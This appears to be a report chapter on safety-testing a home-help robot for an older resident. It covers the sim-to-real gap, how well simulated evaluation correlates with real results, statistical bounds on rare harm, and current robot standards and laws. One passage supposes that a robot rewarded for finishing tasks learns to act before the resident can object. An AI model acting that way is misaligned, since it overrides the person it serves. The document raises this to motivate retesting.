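The home-help company can't let a clumsy robot practise among frail people, so much of its training and testing will take place in simulation. A simulator is a program that calculates how a virtual robot and the objects around it would move, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. A virtual robot can drop ten thousand cups overnight without doing any damage, but a robot trained this way may behave differently in a real kitchen. Perlo and colleagues describe this "reality gap", which engineers also call the sim-to-real gap.

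The gap between simulated and real performance can be very large for one task and almost absent for another. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot entirely in simulation to open a bin, drop a cup in and close the lid. It succeeded in 97% of simulated attempts and none of the real ones. When they used the same method to train the robot to lift a pot onto a stove, it succeeded in 85% of simulated attempts and 91% of real ones.

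### Why learned behaviour fails to transfer

Inaccurate physics is one reason results from simulation may not carry over. A simulator needs a mass and a friction value for every object, and most of these values are guesses. SimFoundry uses a model to estimate them from pictures of the scene. If the resident's cup is heavier or wetter than estimated, a grip that always worked in simulation may let it slip.

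Simulated images also differ from what real cameras record. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of images from that of physics by simulating only one of them at a time. Performance did not drop when the policy received real images and the simulator determined how the arm moved, but it fell by about 25% when the policy controlled the real arm using simulated images. Those images were close to photographs, with small faults, such as missing shadows, that a person would hardly notice. The test covered one policy on three tasks, and the project used only rigid objects. Physics probably matters more for cloth, liquids and people.

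Delay is a third cause. A real robot acts on a picture that is already slightly old, and its motors take time to respond. If the home-help robot learns to brake in a simulator with no delay, but the real machine takes 0.2 seconds to react, then at 1 metre per second it will stop 20 centimetres farther on than it did in simulation. Simulators can also add delays. By default, the simulator in X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives the policy the camera picture from one step earlier so that the program runs faster.

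Even a perfect simulator contains only the scenes that someone put into it. X Square Robot, which makes robots and their control policies, trained four policies on simulated demonstrations and tested them in familiar and unfamiliar simulated settings. The best policy succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar settings and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. On one task, putting a cup on a plate, its success rate fell from 90% to zero. Both kinds of setting were in the same simulator, so neither physics nor image quality can explain the drop. The resident's flat, with its curled rug and constant television, would be unfamiliar in the same way.

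### Three remedies

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy can't rely on any one value. If the virtual cup weighs 200 grams in one run and 350 in the next, the policy has to learn a grip that works for both, and the real cup's weight is likely to be within the range used in training. Ranawaka's team randomised materials, camera positions and, for one robot, the height of the table.

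The team also generated "digital cousins", which are altered versions of an object that a robot can use in the same way, such as a pot with different handles. A robot trained on one virtual pot lifted unfamiliar real pots onto the stove 14% of the time. Adding nine cousins raised this to 64%, with the total number of demonstrations fixed at 1,000. For the bin task, real-world success rose from zero to 45% with three cousins but only to 28% with nine, so more variety is not always better.

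Randomisation covers only the variation that a designer thought of. It may also affect a robot's apparent character. A policy trained on many kinds of floor, including ice, could learn to move slowly on all of them, which would make the robot seem timid to the resident even though nobody designed it to be.

System identification takes the opposite approach, measuring the real machine and adjusting the simulator to match. X Square Robot recorded the movements of its arms while people operated them, then replayed the same commands in simulation. It adjusted two numbers in the simulated controller, which in simplified form works like this:

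motor effort = Kp × (target position − current position) − Kd × current speed

Kp sets how hard a joint pulls towards its target, and Kd sets how strongly the joint resists fast movement. A search program tried many pairs of values and kept the pair that brought the simulated hand closest to the real one in position and angle. It gave extra weight to occasional large errors, which would be hard to see in an average. X Square Robot reports that the remaining differences in position are in the millimetre range.

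The company also warns that the values that best reproduce free movement may not be best for tasks with a lot of contact, because the result then also depends on the object's properties and on unmeasured forces. This applies to any robot that touches people. The home-help company could simulate its arm's free movement perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when the resident leans on it.

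The third remedy is to train on some real data. Ranawaka and colleagues compared three ways of training π0.5, Physical Intelligence's policy for turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table shows how often each version succeeded on a real robot arm.

| Task | Simulated data only | Real data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a bowl and cup on a plate | 96% | 100% | 100% |
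| Put a marker in a drawer | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| Throw a cup in a bin | 20% | 48% | 96% |

Simulated practice worked poorly as a replacement for real demonstrations on the two harder tasks, but very well when added to them. The real data was only about 50 demonstrations per task, which a small team could collect in a few days.

These figures measure skills. If the home-help robot were trained on recordings from real flats, its deference and its handling of medicine would need to be retested, as after any other update.

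### Simulation as a test

A company can also use a simulator to compare finished policies and then try only the best ones on real hardware. The simulator can be wrong about some things, as long as policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality.

Researchers usually check this with the Pearson correlation. For each policy, they subtract the average score of all the policies from its own score, which gives its deviation. They do this separately for the real and simulated scores, and then calculate:

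r = sum of (real deviation × simulated deviation) / √(sum of squared real deviations × sum of squared simulated deviations)

Suppose the company has three policies for carrying tea.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real deviation | Simulated deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.15 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.133 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.033 |

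The products of the deviations add up to 0.035, so the correlation is 0.035 / √(0.035 × 0.0467), or about 0.87. The correlation is this high even though the simulator puts B and C in the wrong order.

A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, is designed to catch such mistakes. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it and records the largest gap in real success between it and any of them. The score is the average of these gaps over all the policies, and zero is perfect. Here A has no violation, while B and C each have one of 0.05, so the average is about 0.033. The score is small because choosing C over B would lower the company's real success rate by only five percentage points.

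Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates are accurate. If the simulator had given 0.40, 0.30 and 0.275, exactly half the real rates, the correlation would be 1 and the rank violation 0. SimFoundry had a similar gap on the dish-stacking task, where π0.5 and an older policy, π0, succeeded in every real run but in only 64% and 34% of simulated runs. The correlation for that task was still 0.88, with no rank violation. A simulator like this can help a company choose between policies, but the company can't use its success rates as estimates of real ones in a safety argument.

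### How closely do simulated and real scores agree?

Three recent projects have compared robots' scores in simulation with their scores in the real world. All three built virtual copies of real scenes so that a robot could attempt the same task in both.

| Project | Published | Paired tasks | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | December 2025 | 6 | Different policies on the same task | 0.90 on average, 0.81 at worst |
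| SimFoundry | June 2026 | 7 | Different policies on the same task | 0.91 on average, 0.81 at worst |
| X2Real | September 2026 | 8 | Different tasks for the same policy | 0.84 for progress, 0.74 for success |

To make a PolaRiS scene, a user films a room for two to five minutes, and a program turns the video into a three-dimensional copy. Another program generates the objects from photographs. The work takes a person less than 20 minutes, so the home-help company could plausibly copy a hundred flats. For each task, Jain and colleagues ran each policy 20 times in reality and 50 times in simulation, and gave partial credit for steps such as picking up a cup.

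They also tested the policies on LIBERO, an older simulated test that uses invented scenes instead of copies of real ones. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although some performed well in reality and others poorly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 95% score for a robot that mostly fails in reality.

Ranawaka and colleagues tested five policies on four easier tasks and three policies on three harder ones, with 25 runs per task. The average rank violation was 0.018. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still give a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven, and five policies would do so about one time in fifty. The correlations were high on all seven tasks, so the agreement between simulated and real scores is unlikely to be luck, but the correlation for any one of the harder tasks is weak evidence.

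Other simulators match real results less closely. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing ones by testing five policies on nine tasks, with 1,115 real runs. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM.

That study also tested whether policies fail for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. It changed the look of the scene, the wording of the instruction, the layout or the object to be handled. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, changes of layout hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects, so a company that relied on it might spend months preparing its robot for new layouts when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem. Each combination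 of policy, task and change had only five real runs, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

### Testing an altered copy of the robot

PolaRiS achieves its high correlation only if the tester first fine-tunes each policy, which means training it a little more. Jain and colleagues collected about 350 demonstrations in 15 simulated scenes, mixed them with real data in a ratio of one to nine, and trained each policy on the mixture for 1,000 steps. None of these scenes or their objects appeared in the test. The extra training was meant to get the policy used to simulated images without teaching it the tasks. When they skipped this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately.

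Ranawaka and colleagues skipped fine-tuning when they compared PolaRiS with their own system, SimFoundry. They rebuilt their scenes in PolaRiS and tested the same policies there. The average correlation between simulated and real results was about 0.31 in PolaRiS, compared with 0.91 in SimFoundry. On the task of putting a cup in a bowl, the PolaRiS correlation was −0.40, because the policy that did worst in reality did best in PolaRiS. On the bin task, every policy scored zero in PolaRiS, so the correlation was undefined.

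This comparison is fair to a user who wants to test unaltered policies, but it does not show that SimFoundry would beat PolaRiS if the tester used PolaRiS as intended. Ranawaka's team also tried π0.5 with the PolaRiS fine-tuning. It did better in the simulated scenes than the ordinary version, but they left it out of the comparison because they were studying unaltered policies. Fine-tuning also helped in the comparison of three simulators, where a small amount raised REALM's correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. According to both that study and Jain's, too much fine-tuning makes simulated and real results agree less.

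Fine-tuning also means that the policy tested in the simulator is not quite the same as the one used in the shop. This may not matter if the company only wants to know which version is best at picking up cups, but it matters more when testing whether a robot with a designed personality is gentle or deferential, because training can change traits that it doesn't target. The company would have to run real trials on both the original and the fine-tuned copy to confirm that they treat people alike. A simulator that works without fine-tuning avoids this problem, which is a reason to prefer it even if its correlation is no higher.

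### The same success by different movements

Unlike the other two correlations, X Square Robot's measures whether the tasks that were hard for a single policy in reality were also hard for it in simulation. The policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, was trained only on real data. For five general tasks, such as sorting fruit and pressing buttons in order, the correlation was 0.96 for success and 0.99 for progress. Adding three tasks that need precision, such as sliding a ring onto a rod, lowered these to 0.74 and 0.84.

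X Square Robot then looked at how the arms had moved. In one task, the robot had to put a bowl in the middle of the table and a spoon in the bowl. Its success rates were fairly close, at 100% in real trials and 80% in simulation, but its movements differed. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while in an example from the simulator it took ten tries. Nearly every simulated run showed the same repeated grabbing.

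In another task, the robot had to place a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf. It succeeded in 70% of real trials but never in simulation. The robot again kept trying, but a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy could not handle folded glasses. Retrying therefore did not hide the simulator's faults as it had in the spoon task, where a failed attempt did not make the next one harder.

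This is a serious problem for testing traits such as gentleness and patience, which depend largely on how a robot does something. A tester who counted only spoons in bowls would conclude that the simulated and real robots behaved much alike, but one who was testing for gentleness would find the real robot gentle and the simulated one rough, because it grabbed at a spoon ten times. Here the simulator made the robot look worse than it was, but an error could also make a robot look better. For example, a simulated robot might pass a chair without touching it when the real one would bump it.

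The home-help company should therefore compare the robot's movements, as well as its results, in simulation and in reality. For each task, it could record the number of attempts, the robot's highest speed near a person, its closest distance to them and the largest force it applies. If the success rates match but these figures don't, the company can use the simulator to test whether the robot delivers the tea, but not whether it is gentle.

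### Correcting a biased simulator

A company can learn something from a simulator that it knows to be wrong, as long as it also measures how wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with a few that they run both ways:

estimated real success = average simulated success in all trials + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

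Suppose the company simulates tea deliveries in 1,000 rooms, and the robot succeeds in 900 of them (90%). The company picks 50 of these rooms at random and repeats the deliveries there with a real robot. The simulated robot succeeded in 46 of those 50 rooms (92%), and the real one succeeds in 40 (80%). The simulation overestimated the success rate in those rooms by 12 percentage points, so the company subtracts 12 points from the overall simulated rate of 90% and estimates a real success rate of 78%. This is slightly lower than the 80% from the real trials alone, because the simulated results suggest that the 50 rooms were a little easier than the other 950.

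The method also gives a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true average with a stated probability. The range narrows only if the gap between real and simulated results varies less from trial to trial than the real results do, so an inaccurate simulator can still help if its errors are fairly consistent.

Badithela and colleagues combined real and simulated tests of a robot arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They had trained one policy only to put a tomato on a plate, and tested how well it handled other objects. They used 60 objects in both settings and up to 700 more in simulation only. Real and simulated scores for the same objects had a correlation of 0.72, and the additional simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. They estimate that getting an equally narrow interval without simulation would have required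 over 25% more real testing.

For a second policy, the paired scores had a correlation of 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%. When the team left out the most difficult starting position for that policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulated trials no longer helped. Even with 50,000 simulated trials, the uncertainty in the paired trials limits how narrow the interval can be.

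A saving of a fifth or a quarter is useful but modest, and far from replacing real tests. The method also assumes that the paired cases are a random sample of the places where the robot will work. If the company borrows 50 flats from its own employees, it will measure the simulator's error only for employees' homes, which may have fewer curled rugs and walking frames than customers' homes.

### What a success rate cannot show about rare harm

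All these methods estimate an average. A resident considering living with the robot will also want to know how often it will hurt her, and she can learn very little about that from an average success rate. For example, a robot that delivers the tea 99 times and scalds her once has a success rate of 99%.

The natural approach is to run many trials and count the injuries. If each trial independently has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no injuries occur, the tester sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p to find the highest rate of harm consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

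| Trials without any harm | Highest rate of harm still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

Jain and colleagues ran 20 real-world trials per task for each policy. This is enough to compare policies, which was their purpose. But a robot that hurt no one in 20 trials could still cause harm about one time in seven.

At two minutes each, 30,000 trials would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of testing around the clock. If the robot caused harm once during testing, the company would need about 47,000 trials to support the same bound. A rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. If the robot passes within reach of the resident 50 times a day and injures her on 1 pass in 10,000, she will be hurt nearly twice a year.

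The assumption that trials are independent is easy to break. Thirty thousand deliveries in one flat are mostly repeats of the same delivery. If the danger comes from a particular kind of rug, and that flat doesn't have one, the trials can't reveal it. The company should count homes as well as deliveries. Twenty homes without an accident are still consistent with a serious hazard in 14% of homes, however many deliveries the robot made in each.

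Simulation makes it practical to run 30,000 trials, but they are evidence about real harm only if the simulator includes whatever causes the harm. If the virtual resident never grabs the robot's arm for balance, even a million runs won't include the fall that happens when the arm goes slack. The paired-trial method doesn't remove this limit, because its correction depends on the real trials. If 50 real trials produce no harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 6%.

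A simulator is more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out. The company can have a program search thousands of virtual rooms for the arrangement that brings the robot closest to a person's head, then rebuild it with a padded dummy. Some of the dangers will turn out to be false alarms, as the failures with the glasses were, but checking each one takes an afternoon. Where the harm depends on speed or distance, a safety filter can support a stronger argument that the robot is safe than any number of trials.

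### Simulated people

The robots in these comparisons moved cups, spoons and toy food. The home-help robot also has to deal with a resident, who is harder to simulate accurately than a cup. The simulation has to reproduce how she reaches, hesitates and stumbles, as well as how she talks and makes decisions.

Developers need such simulated people for training as well as testing. An agent that always practises with the same partner learns that partner's habits. If the virtual resident always takes an offered cup within half a second, the robot may learn to let go then. It would drop the cup if a real resident, with one hand on her walking frame, needed three seconds to take it.

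One remedy is to train the robot with many simulated partners who have different traits. Some virtual residents could be quick and others slow, and some could change their minds halfway, ignore the robot or refuse to let go of the cup. This is domain randomisation applied to people, and it has the same weakness, because the partners vary only in ways that a designer has thought of or a program can generate. For example, training with virtual residents who differ only in speed, however many there are, would not prepare the robot for a resident who is deaf in her left ear.

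Training with varied partners can also conflict with a designed trait. Suppose the company rewards the robot for finishing tasks. With a partner who often changes her mind, the robot may learn to act before she can object, because it finishes more tasks that way. This would make it less deferential. When the company retests the robot's deference, it should therefore use partners who were not part of the training.

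A language model can simulate the resident in conversation, as one simulated the user for Lu's and Pulipaka's teams. Researchers can then run thousands of conversations, including distressing ones that they could not ethically stage with real people. But the results apply to real users only if the model behaves like them in the ways that matter. A transcript can seem natural and still lack the pauses, mishearings and sudden changes of subject that a real resident would produce.

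Some simulation errors can be expected. Personas can fade in long conversations, so a model playing a stubborn grandson might become helpful and reasonable after half an hour, when a real one would be getting bored and more likely to cause trouble. Models may also judge behaviour differently from people, as they did in Contreras's study. If the same language model plays the resident and reports how satisfied she was, the company may end up with a robot that scores well with language models but not with real residents.

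The company can test its simulated residents in the same way that Badithela's team tested simulated objects. It could recruit 60 older people at random from its likely customers and ask each to live with the robot for a day. It would then run the same day with a simulated version of each person, based on an interview, and compare the robot's behavior in the two, such as how often it obeyed a request to stop, how often it interrupted, and how long it waited before repeating a question. Each person should count as one case, because repeated requests from the same person are not independent tests.

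If the paired results agree well, the company can simulate more residents to narrow the estimate. If they don't, it will know that its simulated residents can't stand in for real ones. It should also check the results for people with hearing loss, dementia or a strong accent separately, because the simulator could be accurate on average and still be wrong about all of these groups.

### Does a designed trait carry over?

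None of the robot studies in this comparison gave the robot a designed personality, so they don't show whether one would carry over from simulation to the real world. PolaRiS, SimFoundry, X2Real and the two studies of how to use simulators all measured whether a robot could handle objects. A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results for putting cups in bowls is not evidence that a robot that is patient in simulation will be patient in a real kitchen.

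The driving systems STAGE and *Drive My Way* have adjustable styles, but the results described here come from simulators. In the experiment by Becker's team, the impression made by an agreeable character seems to have carried over from written chats to a physical robot, but the experiment did not test whether the robot's actions matched predictions based on the chats.

In software, trained characters became much harder to recognise once the models moved from chat to using tools. This is the most direct warning that results from simulation may not carry over, since moving from a simulated flat to a real one changes far more.

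To test whether deference carries over, the company would need to try a deferential and a plain version of the robot, both in simulation and in real flats. Suppose the deferential version stops on request 95% of the time in simulation and the plain version 60%, but in real flats the figures are 80% and 70%. The effect of the trait has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 10. The simulation still ranks the versions correctly, so its rank violation is zero and, with only two versions, the correlation is therefore 1.

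The company would also need enough real trials to detect an effect of that size. With 100 trials of each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so a true effect of 10 could easily go undetected. With 400 of each, the margin falls to about 6 points. If the real effect is that small, the company should look at what went wrong in the other 20% of trials before it adjusts the personality, since the robot may, for example, not have heard her over the television.

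## What do safety certificates and laws cover today?

The company can run all these trials itself, but a shop, an insurer or a care service will probably want an outside body to confirm that the robot is safe. UL Solutions, an American testing firm, already certifies consumer and commercial robots, so the company could get much of the robot's hardware certified now. Certifying the robot's character would be much harder, because the main robot standards deal with motion, force, electricity and the reliability of controls.

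### How certification works

Engineers begin with a risk assessment, in which they list the robot's hazards and estimate how badly and how often each could hurt someone. They try to remove the worst hazards by design, for example by fitting a motor too weak to crush a finger. Where a hazard remains, they add a protective measure and warn users about any risk that is left.

A safety function is a protective measure that the robot's control system carries out, such as slowing the arm when a person comes within reach. The current edition of ISO 13849-1, from 2023, sets out how reliable such a function must be. Engineers determine the required performance level, from a to e, by asking whether an injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it.

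| Performance level | Highest rate of dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| b | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| c | 3 in 1 million hours |
| d | 1 in 1 million hours |
| e | 1 in 10 million hours |

Suppose the resident is near a fast-moving arm many times a day, and the arm could break a hip. An engineer who assumes the resident can step out of the way, as a healthy adult could, would require level d. But the resident walks with a frame and may not be able to step aside, which would raise the requirement to level e.

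Level d allows a robot to lose its protection about once in a million hours, or 114 years. If 10,000 robots are always switched on, they run for a total of 240,000 hours a day, so one of them could lose its protection about every four days. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a person also has to be in the way at the time.

The performance level describes how rarely a function fails, not whether the engineers chose the right one, so the arm that goes slack when the resident grabs it could still meet level e.

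The company then tests each function, for instance by measuring the robot's stopping distance or by unplugging a sensor to check that the robot stops. An outside body reviews the risk assessment and the design, repeats or witnesses some of the tests, and issues a certificate for that model. The law often doesn't require a certificate, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told an industry conference that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for one (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

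### Which standard fits a home-help robot?

The best-known robot standard, ISO 10218, is for factories. Its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (third edition, 2025), deals with the robot itself. The requirements include emergency stops, monitored speed limits and cybersecurity. The standard also covers letting people work close to a moving arm, either by having the robot slow down or stop as a person approaches or by limiting the force of any contact. The company's engineers could borrow these methods, but they could not certify the robot to this standard because it excludes service robots, healthcare robots and consumer products.

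ISO 13482 is a better match. Its current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots, and UL Solutions certifies products to it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* will replace that edition. It covers robots for personal and commercial use, and bases its requirements on the conditions under which people and robots touch. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that the new edition was still awaiting final approval. A company seeking a certificate this autumn therefore has to use the 2014 edition, which was written years before robots began to talk through large language models.

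UL Solutions also certifies products to UL 3300, an American and Canadian standard. UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024) covers a product's robotic functions and supplements the ordinary safety standard for its other functions. It also covers commercial robots that work without a trained person present.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

An emergency stop usually works by cutting power to the motors. A robot with a broad wheeled base, such as the home-help robot, then stands still. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so it could fall on the person who pressed the button. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall, with its weight spread evenly, pivots at its feet as it falls, its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second. That is 28 times the speed limit that the home-help company sets for its robot's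 arm near people.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), should eventually deal with this danger. It applies to any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels it has. Franklin said the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped robots by whether they can fall over.

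ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By June 2026 they had produced a committee draft, and they aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026.

Even then, the standard will not cover a humanoid in someone's home. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and ISO refers makers of other robots to standards such as ISO 13482. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the main safety standards lag behind the technology.

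China is building a broader set of standards for humanoids and other robots that use AI. According to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, a committee under China's industry ministry presented the system in late February 2026. Its six parts cover common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. More than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users helped develop it. The part on safety and ethics could include rules about a robot's conduct, but the category alone does not set a pass mark for patience or deference.

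### Who was in control when it happened?

After an accident, investigators have to find out whether the robot was acting on its own. In an article on Mondaq (2026), an American product liability lawyer writes that NEO, a home humanoid from 1X Technologies, is roughly 60% to 70% autonomous. A remote operator wearing a virtual reality headset handles the rest. If NEO knocked someone over, the fault might lie with its control policy, the operator or the connection between the operator and the robot. Who was in control can also determine which standard applies, because ISO 25785-1 excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator.

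The lawyer argues that no coherent American framework governs such robots, and expects the first lawsuit over a serious injury in a home to involve long disputes over data. The injured person's experts would need the robot's decision logs, its sensor records and the exact version of its AI model. If the robot had a designed personality, they would also need the system prompt and any style setting to tell whether it followed its instructions.

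That difference matters because American law offers an injured person three main arguments: the design was defective, the particular robot had a manufacturing fault, or the company failed to warn her. Suppose the home-help robot brings a second dose of tablets because it is deferential. All its parts worked, so she would have to argue that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate. The lawyer adds that if a robot keeps learning after it is sold, even its design is hard to define.

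### The EU's Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers that sell machinery in the European Union must meet the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation exempts household appliances that already fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. The company would first have to establish whether a robot with an arm counts as a household appliance.

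Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation always requires an outside body to assess six categories. Four are traditional products such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the outside body has to assess only the systems that perform the safety functions.

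Whether a robot needs an outside assessment depends on whether machine learning performs a safety function. The company may need an outside body to assess a neural network that detects people and stops the arm, but probably not if ordinary code and a simple distance sensor do this instead, however much of the robot's other behaviour comes from a language model. The design with ordinary code is safer and spares the company an outside assessment, but it also means that nobody independent has to examine the robot's personality. It is debatable whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as "self-evolving".

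The regulation does apply to personality in other ways. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, quotes a passage that requires the manufacturer's own risk assessment to include foreseeable hazards from the way a machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. Another requires such machines, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately in words or gestures and to tell operators what they are going to do and why. A third covers psychological stress from interacting with a machine.

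These requirements are close to what the resident needs when she and the robot both reach across the table. But they have no equivalent of a performance level, so the company would have to decide for itself how quickly and how often people should be able to tell what the arm will do.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

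Machinery will follow a separate route. The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues complained that the two laws overlapped confusingly. The change should reduce that problem, but manufacturers will have to wait for the details.

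The new law also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system no longer counts as one if its only purpose is non-safety user assistance, convenience or something similar, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

This wording applies more clearly to a broken sensor than to a bad personality trait. The company could argue that its language model provides user assistance, and that a deferential robot has not malfunctioned when it brings a second dose, because it did what its developer designed it to do. A regulator could reply that an overdose is a malfunction whatever caused it. The regulator's reading protects residents better, but the text does not clearly settle which reading is correct. Even if the regulator won, the model would be high-risk only if the product also needed an outside assessment, which depends on the six categories in the Machinery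 Regulation.

### Laws about personality itself

Some newer laws deal directly with AI systems that behave like companions. They mainly cover emotional dependence, self-harm and whether people know they are talking to a machine.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and styles of communication in order to interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, providers would have to detect extreme emotions and dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, have a person take over if a user threatened suicide, and encourage older users to name an emergency contact.

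Under the draft, a provider would also have to submit a safety assessment to the regulator when it launched such a service, made major changes to it or reached a million registered users. The requirement for major changes would cover updates that alter a personality.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The law could therefore cover a home-help robot with a warm personality but not a plain one with identical hardware.

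An operator covered by SB 243 must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish the procedure. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be children to take a break. From 1 July 2027, the operator must report each year how many crisis referrals it made and describe its procedures.

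A low number of referrals could mean that few users were in distress or that the chatbot failed to notice those who were. SB 243 doesn't require a test that could distinguish between these, such as long conversations with simulated users whose distress the tester already knows about.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover a robot that used a lonely resident's affection to empty her savings account, but it probably wouldn't cover an honest robot that is too obliging.

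A new EU Toy Safety Regulation will make a child's mental health part of a toy's safety assessment from 1 August 2030. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk products will also apply directly to some toys from August 2028. Manufacturers of AI toys will still have to choose how long their test conversations last, and the US PIRG Education Fund's tests are a reason to make them long.

### When good manners are part of a safety function

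A robot's social behaviour can affect its safety even when its movements are faultless. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire studied this in an experimental home with Care-O-bot, a mobile assistant robot. The University of York's *Assuring safety and social credibility* summarises their finding that a robot with poor social behaviour is also less effective at protecting people.

A home robot often has to ask a person to deal with a hazard. If it notices a dangerous power socket but can't switch it off, it can only warn the resident, and the warning protects her only if she acts on it. In one experiment, a robot followed social norms with one group of people and broke them with another. In the first group, 71% responded to its second warning about a power socket, compared with 31% in the other group.

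Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* gives these figures as the biggest difference between the groups, so they overstate the usual effect. They also come from a single experiment on good manners, which are not the same as a lasting warm character. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that engineers can keep personality and safety separate. If the company relies on spoken warnings to reduce a risk, the robot's manner is part of the protective measure. The company should then measure how often residents act on the warnings, because an ISO 13849 performance level can show that the loudspeaker works but not that residents listen to it.

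Users may also change the robot's social behaviour themselves. In other work at Hertfordshire, researchers let people define new behaviours, such as telling the resident when the doorbell rings, for a Care-O-bot in a house full of sensors. The home-help robot's user might tell it never to interrupt her while the television is on. This reasonable request would also stop it from warning her about a pan on fire.

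A testing body cannot examine every rule that a resident might add after the robot is certified, but it could test the simpler claim that no such rule can switch off a fixed list of urgent warnings or change a safety limit. For example, testers could give the robot hundreds of rules that might block a warning, then set off the smoke sensor and check that the robot still warns the resident.

There are fewer standards for care than for machinery. In *Scoping an industry safety standard for robots in health and social care*, Harper, Menon, Harrington and colleagues point out that no British or international standard covers the nature and quality of the care that a robot helps to provide. They want care services that use robots to meet the same standards as services that use only people.

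### An assurance case for the home-help robot

The company can now draft its assurance case. It should begin with the narrow claim that the robot is safe enough to bring drinks and give medicine reminders to one older person who lives alone in a flat without stairs. The claim does not cover helping her to stand or walk.

| Claim | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The arm and base keep to their speed and force limits near people | Risk assessment, performance levels and outside tests | Certifiable now |
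| 2. The robot does not catch fire, give shocks or tip over in ordinary use | Standard product tests | Certifiable now |
| 3. The locked drawer releases no more than one dose at each scheduled time | Tests of the lock and clock, including power cuts | Supportable by evidence |
| 4. The robot stops on request in at least 80% of trials in every unfamiliar situation | Repeated trials in fresh sessions | Supportable by evidence |
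| 5. It still does so after an hour of conversation | The same trials late in long sessions, for each software version | Supportable by evidence |
| 6. The resident can tell what the arm is reaching for | Reaching trials with older volunteers | Supportable by evidence |
| 7. The robot never hands anyone a harmful object | Tests of a limited number of objects and situations | Unsupported |
| 8. The resident does not come to rely on the arm to hold her up | Nothing beyond short studies of trust | Unsupported |
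| 9. The robot is safe because it is warm and deferential | Nothing that separates the traits from the safety limits | Unsupported |

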